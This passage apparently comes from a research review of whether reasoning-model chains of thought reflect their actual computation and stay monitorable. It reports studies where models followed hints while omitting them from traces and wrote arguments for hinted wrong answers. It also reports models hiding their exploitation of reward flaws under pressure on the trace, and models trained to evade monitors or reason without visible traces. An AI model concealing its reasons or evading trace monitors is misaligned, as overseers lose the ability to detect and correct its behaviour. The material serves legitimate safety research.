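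Recovery can take a lot of extra text. Inserting Wikipedia text made the smallest model's traces 665% longer. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote traces about 400% longer even after a correct step from another model was inserted, so repairing damage can't explain all of its extra length. This outlier also raises the study's averages across models.

#### The effect of style

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to preserve the content. It also shortened the traces of seven of the nine models. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about earlier reasoning. That share rose after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Only 7% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of their own sentences.

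Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. To test this, they added "Wait" right after each change on the logic problems. This raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the change was the start of an unrelated trace, inserted 10% of the way through the original. It added only about one point or less after a wrong step or a false fact. Prompting doubt therefore seems to help mainly when the model would otherwise follow a new topic, perhaps because it questions plain errors without prompting.

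The change in style may not be the only reason for the loss of accuracy. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases in each subject with the originals and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, so some paraphrases may have introduced errors. A paraphrase can also lose information by dropping a hedge. For example, changing "This is probably 12" to "This is 12" removes the sign that the result needs checking.

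### When an edit has a large effect

Edits do not always understate a model's reliance on its trace. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and had it follow chains of two to six facts, writing the name it reached at each step. They then replaced one of these names with another that would lead to a different, known answer. In a second condition, they kept the text unchanged and replaced the original name's activations at one layer with the other name's.

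Editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for copying activations and about 11% for copying them to random positions. The gap between editing text and copying activations was about 20 percentage points for chains of two facts and 7 points for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps.

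However, copying activations may understate the effect. It replaces the activations at only one layer, so later tokens can still read the original name from the layers below. When the researchers instead copied activations into the fact in the question and had the model write the whole trace again, the answer changed in 83% of cases. They treat this rate as the ceiling for their method, but text edits changed the answer more often. Part of the gap between text edits and copied activations may therefore come from the limits of copying activations.

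The contrast with the blackmail scenario makes sense if the effect of an edit depends on whether the next step requires the edited text. In a chain of facts, the written name determines which fact to look up, and when an edit changes that name, the model usually continues from the wrong one. An inserted "I'm not sure" contains nothing the next step requires.

Because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer, their test also helps distinguish whether the model used the edited content or was just disrupted by the edit. If an edit produces the predicted answer, that is good evidence that the model can use the step, even if it is unclear how often it would do so without the edit.

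### A hint that influences many steps

Some influences are spread so widely across a trace that changing any single sentence does not reveal them. Macar and colleagues studied one such influence using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They told R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which this hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

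They then used a form of mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first sentence of the hinted trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hint can then influence the continuations only through the words of the trace, so the result estimates the hint's indirect effect, as defined in the pen example.

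The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so the hint's influence persisted after the hint was removed, and no single sentence accounted for most of that influence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

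Testing one sentence at a time could miss this. In an invented example, 20 sentences each raise the probability of the hinted answer by 3 percentage points, and together they raise it by 60. But with 100 rollouts in each condition, chance alone often produces differences of 7 points, so no single sentence's effect would be distinguishable from noise.

A follow-up on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, makes the interpretation less certain. It tested two smaller models on the same hinted traces, then on traces in which the original model had seen no hint and answered correctly. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that the trace led to.

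| Model and trace | Without the trace | With the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hinted trace | 30% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, correct trace | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hinted trace | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct trace | 36% | 84% |

Correct traces shifted answers towards their conclusions about as strongly as hinted ones did, so this effect is not specific to hints. The follow-up also found duplicates in the published data, which had only 38 different questions among 47 entries. A useful control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the share of wrong answers rose just as gradually with those traces, the hint might mainly make such traces more common, without biasing each step in a distinctive way.

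These results also limit the claim that off-policy text has little effect. Reasoning from another model greatly changed both smaller models' answers. Evidently, a long, coherent passage can redirect a model even when a single off-policy sentence does not.

### How the methods compare

The table compares four common methods. The costs are for a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*.

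| Method | What it holds fixed | Effect it estimates | Main failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | The trace up to the cut | How a step changes the answer the model can give at once | Misses plans that the model has not carried out | 14,400 short answers, at 100 per sentence |
| Number corruption, scored by forced answers | The wording up to the cut, apart from the changed numbers | How a step's content changes the immediate answer | Other text can supply the right value, and steps without numbers need another kind of edit | About 580 short answers, at four per step |
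| Attention suppression | The wording of the whole trace | Roughly, the direct effect on each later step | Creates gaps in attention that never occur in normal use | 144 passes over the finished trace |
| Resampling | The text before the step | The total effect on later steps or the answer | Misses a step if the model can reach the same result another way | 14,400 rollouts, about 30 million tokens |

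Resampling fails most seriously for strong models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong enough model reaches the right answer when resampled from any step. Every step then appears unimportant, even if the model could not answer without writing some intermediate steps.

### The case for cheaper methods

The compute needed for resampling also grows quickly with trace length. A trace three times as long has about three times as many sentences, and each rollout is about three times as long, so resampling takes about nine times as much compute. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach currently suits offline analysis better than monitoring a model while it runs. Attention suppression generates no new text and needs only one forward pass for each sentence it blocks, or about 600,000 processed tokens for an average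 trace in *Thought Anchors*.

Researchers can also use methods that need less compute to answer questions that resampling can't. Bogdan and colleagues introduced suppression because total effects gave them limited precision in mapping links between individual sentences. Edits can test errors that resampling would rarely or never produce. When a model is forced to answer straight after an edit, it also can't write a correction first. This may partly explain why corrupted numbers often change forced answers, while the models in the robustness study recovered so well when they could continue.

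These advantages come with a greater reliance on assumptions. Bogdan and colleagues state that suppression works only if blocking attention does not cause problems by giving the model unfamiliar input, so they compared it with resampling. The two correlated only weakly, so suppression would be a poor way to choose a few sentences for resampling. Using forced answers to choose them would tend to leave out plans. The change-detection method of Bigelow and colleagues needs fewer rollouts and still measures total effects.

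Another way to save compute is to spread the rollouts over many traces, as one experiment in *Thought Branches* did. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants and generated 500 traces for each version of a CV. They resampled only once from each sentence, then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. *Global CoT Analysis* describes *Thought Branches* as resampling a single trace, which leaves out this experiment.

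This distinguished sentences that affect a decision from those that only correlate with it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, which was already settled by then. The reminder "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points. These averages show how a kind of sentence usually affects a decision, but they can't identify which step mattered in a particular trace.

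## Does the written structure match what happens inside the model?

Researchers who label the steps of a trace and draw links between them are describing a text. To treat that description as an account of the model's computation, they have to make up to three assumptions:

- Kinds of step that differ in the text, such as recalling a rule and doing arithmetic, also differ inside the model.
- When the text presents one step as following from another, the model used the earlier step to produce the later one.
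- The text mentions what shaped the answer.

Each can be true without the others. Suppose the pen question comes with a note saying that a teacher expects the answer £8, and the model writes the same four sentences as before. Its activations may clearly mark "4 × 2 = 8" as arithmetic even if the model took the 8 from the note. Or the model may have worked out the 8 from the 4 but skipped a check because the note gave the same answer, and not mentioned the note.

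### Kinds of step in the activations

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of reasoning step in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. The eight kinds are extracting information from the question, translating it into symbols, splitting the problem into parts, recalling a rule, deducing, rearranging algebra, doing arithmetic and giving the final answer. They follow the stages of problem solving in George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*.

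For each model and problem set, the researchers kept 500 to 700 correct responses and used GPT-5 to divide the traces into labelled stretches. People checked 84 of these stretches, and GPT-5's label matched the majority view in 64 (76%). They checked only the labels, not where each stretch began and ended.

The team then computed a direction in the activations for each label by subtracting averages, much as Venhoff and colleagues did for backtracking. A new stretch scores high for a label if its activations point in that label's direction. They computed the directions on one set of traces and tested them on another.

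A probe might succeed by detecting wording or position alone, since arithmetic contains digits and final answers come last. To check this, the team trained simpler classifiers, one given only a stretch's position in the trace and others given only its words. The table shows the probability that a stretch with a given label scores higher than one without it, averaged over the labels. Guessing gives 0.5.

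| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage of activations over words was smaller, at 0.041. Other controls support the same conclusion. The Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919 on stretches containing words typical of a different label, and at least 0.916 when the researchers compared only stretches from the same part of the trace. It also worked on GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 without retraining.

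The kinds of step were most distinct in the middle layers. In early layers, the signal was concentrated on a few tokens, and common words such as "so" and "the" scored much the same in every kind of step. By the middle layers, the signal had spread across the whole stretch of text, and the same word scored differently in different kinds of step. In the last layer, the groups mixed again.

The probe could also identify the kind of step when the step was wrong. In traces with incorrect answers, it scored 0.955 on stretches that contained a factual error and 0.971 on similar stretches without one. The activations thus seem to differ between a calculation and a recalled rule, largely regardless of whether the calculation is right.

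These results support the first assumption, but the comparison with wording supports it less strongly than it appears to. The word-based classifiers ignored word order and everything before the stretch, while the activations reflect all the preceding text. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading, so the text must contain enough information to recover most of them. A model might also represent the kind of step because it has understood what it wrote, without using that information to choose what comes next. Running the same probes on a model that is only reading another model's trace would help to distinguish these possibilities. Jeong and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly diagnostic. Unlike the steering experiments on backtracking, it did not test whether the directions can change a model's behaviour.

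#### The attention-masking test

Jeong and colleagues tested where the signal comes from. They reran the model on a finished trace, keeping every word the same, but blocked the first token of a stretch from attending to the 30 tokens before it. They then measured how much that token's score for its own label changed. For example, a calculation might begin with "So", which gives little indication of what follows. A drop in that token's score would mean that the model had been using the preceding text to recognise the start of a calculation.

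The average score fell by 0.44, on a scale with no natural unit. The fall was significant for five of the eight labels, but not for splitting the problem, deducing or rearranging algebra. Blocking a randomly chosen earlier passage generally had less effect than blocking the one just before, but few cases were suitable for that comparison.

As a further control, the team labelled passages of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* by function, such as question, response or speculation, and applied the same block. The average score did not fall, which Jeong and colleagues take as a sign that the dependence is specific to reasoning. But the probe for fiction scored close to guessing, averaging 0.551 over layers compared with 0.936 for reasoning, so there was little signal for the block to remove.

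The test shows that the model uses recent context to represent the kind of step it is starting, but the researchers measured only an internal score, not the text that followed.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tested which internal features have a causal effect by switching off different groups of them. Features active both when the model answered directly and when it wrote a trace accounted for essentially all of the effect, and features active only during the trace added nothing. So a pattern that appears only while a model reasons in writing may have no influence on the outcome. The trace could still matter, because the model could apply the same features to a new intermediate result at each step.

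### Links in the text and links in the computation

The links in the ReasoningFlow graphs come from reading the text, while attention suppression measures influence inside the model. If models use the steps that readers link, pairs of steps with high suppression scores should usually be linked in the graphs.

Lee and colleagues tested this on traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, using AIME and GPQA questions. They ranked pairs of steps by suppression score and checked how many of the highest-ranked pairs had a link. The scores did better than random guessing, but in all four combinations of model and question set, they were not significantly better than a rule that links each step to the nearest steps before it without using the model.

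Linking each step to the one before it is a hard rule to beat. Suppose, for illustration, that a trace has 100 steps and 160 links, half of them between consecutive steps. The rule would propose 99 links, and 80 would be right. A random pair of steps would have only about a 3% chance of being linked. To do better than the rule, suppression would have to identify many of the 80 longer links without proposing many false ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the distance between steps accounts for most of the agreement they found between suppression scores and links.

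#### Annotation errors

The mismatch may come partly from the graphs, because language models drew most of them and made many mistakes with links. Lee and colleagues examined 30 pairs of steps that had extremely high suppression scores but no link. In seven cases (23.3%), the annotator had made an error. In the other 23, the steps were either unconnected or connected only through intermediate steps.

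Annotation errors therefore explain only a minority of these cases, but the check has two limits that make this conclusion less certain. Suppression also changes the stored states of the steps in between, so it can detect an indirect connection, which the check counts as a mismatch. The check also covers only pairs with extreme scores and omits the opposite mismatch, where the graph has a link but suppression has little effect. The annotator's instructions may also have favoured the nearest-step rule, because they include a hint that the source of a link is usually close to the step that depends on it. An annotator that relies too heavily on this hint will miss long links and add short ones, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

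#### Influence and support as different relations

Even perfect graphs and perfect measurements of influence might not match, because one step can logically support another without having much direct influence on it. Suppose a trace states "x = 5", discusses something else for ten sentences, repeats "Recall that x = 5" and concludes "so 2x = 10". The conclusion depends on the value of x, but the model can get that value from either sentence, so blocking one of them may change almost nothing. An earlier step can also influence a later one without supplying any premise, by setting the notation or phrasing. Suppression scores include such effects because they average over every token in the later step.

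Lee and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a real gap between the structure of the text and the mechanism behind it. But other evidence suggests that the linked steps do matter to the model. When Liu and colleagues removed all the earlier steps except the linked ones, the model's predictions for the final answer hardly changed. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of artificial logic problems in which a probe recovered the correct links from the difference between two steps' activations. That suppression didn't beat a simple rule is therefore stronger evidence that it is a poor way to find links than that models don't use linked steps. A fairer test would compare linked and unlinked pairs that are equally far apart, so that distance couldn't explain the result.

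### Hints that a trace leaves out

A trace can omit something that affected the answer even if the model used every step in it. In April 2025, Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, while others were more troubling, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

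The test compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the hint. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D without a hint and C when data attached to the question pointed to C. The hint evidently changed the answer, but the trace didn't mention it, so the trace was an incomplete account of the model's reasons.

When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the troubling hints, a group that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was higher, at 41%, and R1's was lower, at 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

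Anthropic also tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model mention hints more often. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only the outcome. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU questions and 20% on GPQA. Another experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

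These traces clearly violate the third assumption. The result is weaker evidence about the other two, because the arguments for the wrong answer may still have influenced what the model wrote next. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, a hint's effect spread over many sentences and persisted through those sentences after they removed the hint.

#### Hints that require calculation

Anthropic acknowledges that its questions may have been too easy to require a trace. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write anything down, but it may need to when a hint takes several steps to work out.

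Later work supports this distinction. In eleven models, Dhoot replicated what Emmons and colleagues call the "necessity effect". The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint required calculation, they wrote the calculation in the trace. For example, a hypothetical hint might give the correct option's position as the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 4. The model would have to work out that 3⁷ is 2,187 and the remainder is 3, and a reader could see this calculation in the trace.

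The hint test therefore measures omission in cases where a model can most easily leave an influence out of its written reasoning. The low rates at which models mention the hint probably don't apply to influences that take long reasoning to act on, but they may well apply to a preference or bias that needs no calculation. A model's most important reason for an answer could be of either kind.

Other studies examine the broader question of monitorability, which is how well someone reading a trace can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read traces outperform those that see only a model's actions, and leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer traces are usually easier to monitor. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that traces that left out the hint were longer, because a long trace can reveal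 a good deal about a model's behaviour and still omit one short hint.

Earlier work found that monitorability can improve as a side effect early in reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this across model families and subjects and found that the improvement is not universal and depends strongly on the training data, including how diverse they are. A plateau like the one Anthropic observed may therefore reflect one training setup rather than a general limit.

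### Forcing the text and the computation to match

Researchers can restrict a model's input instead of testing whether it uses the steps it should. CausalCoT, a method from October 2026, divides a problem into sub-questions and gives the model only the direct premises of each one. In the pen problem, the model would multiply the number of groups by the price with only the 4 and the £2 in its input. It couldn't take the 8 from a note about the expected answer, because neither the note nor the original question would be there. But if an earlier sub-question gave 5 instead of 4, the model would have no other text from which to recover the correct value.

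The method increases causal sensitivity, which is broadly how much an output responds to changes in the steps it should depend on. This addresses the second assumption, because text can pass only along the written links. But the method restricts only the model's input, not its computation. The model could still ignore a premise and rely on something it learned in training, or add a bias at any sub-question without mentioning it. It may also fail a sub-question simply because it wasn't given a premise it needed. A gain in sensitivity under these conditions also does not show how a model uses an ordinary trace, where it can attend to everything at once.

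*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar, and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which leaves the whole trace visible but changes the reward. In an extra stage of training, the model gets a higher reward when its trace is more informative about its output. This is measured by mutual information, which is zero when knowing the trace does not help predict the output. The method needs no human labels and no monitor that the model could learn to deceive.

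The team first tried the training on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed the traces or rewarded the model for evading a monitor. The traces became easier to monitor in all three. In models without such damage, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the trace and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

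However, a trace can predict the output without giving the reasons for it. If a hint points to C and the trace contains an argument for C that never mentions the hint, the trace still predicts the answer perfectly. Mutual information rewards agreement between trace and output, so hint tests before and after this training would show whether it also reduces such omissions.

### Whether the match will last

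Traces could become less informative in at least two ways. A model could learn to control what it writes and leave out anything that would reveal its reasons. It could also become able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so the trace would no longer have to contain the important steps.

#### Control over the trace

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested how well 13 reasoning models can control their traces. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

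*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that models follow instructions about what they write better in their answers than in their reasoning traces. When given instructions like avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. Scores for the leading models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often remarked in the trace that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail, so they had evidently understood the instruction.

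Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

These figures are reassuring about deliberate concealment, but OpenAI notes that following style instructions is only a proxy for hiding a harmful goal. A model that can't avoid a word throughout a long trace might still be able to leave out one fact. The hint tests show that omissions can be common even when the model isn't told to conceal anything.

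Control also varies between model families. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

In a later OpenAI paper from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. This seems to contradict the earlier result for reinforcement learning, but that result came from a single small model trained on mathematics. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

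Rewarding or penalising the contents of the trace risks making it a less accurate record of what the model does. Cheng quotes an example from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, about a small training run in which the trace affected the reward. Among the cases where the model exploited flaws in the reward, the share in which it didn't mention doing so rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of such exploitation in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it in the traces fell by 61%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the traces did not affect the reward, so the pressure on the trace probably caused the change.

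A small amount of such pressure may have little effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and saw no clear loss of monitorability. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability.

#### Reasoning without a trace

Pachocki and colleagues also measured how well models reason without writing a trace. Models did this better when they had lower perplexity, meaning that they predicted text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also helped.

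*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without a trace. This is a correlation, and base models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so perplexity itself may not be the cause. That matters little for monitoring if perplexity and the ability to work without a trace keep improving together.

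A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly for each token, so it can do more computation before it has to output any text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design, according to draganover.

The necessity effect would weaken if models could do more reasoning without writing it out. Whether a hint appears in the trace depends on whether the model can act on it without writing, so a model's successor may no longer need to write out the same calculation. The same applies to the intermediate values in the arithmetic and counting tasks.

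A model that can skip steps may still write them out and use them, and Pachocki and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute's tests of leading models before their release show that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
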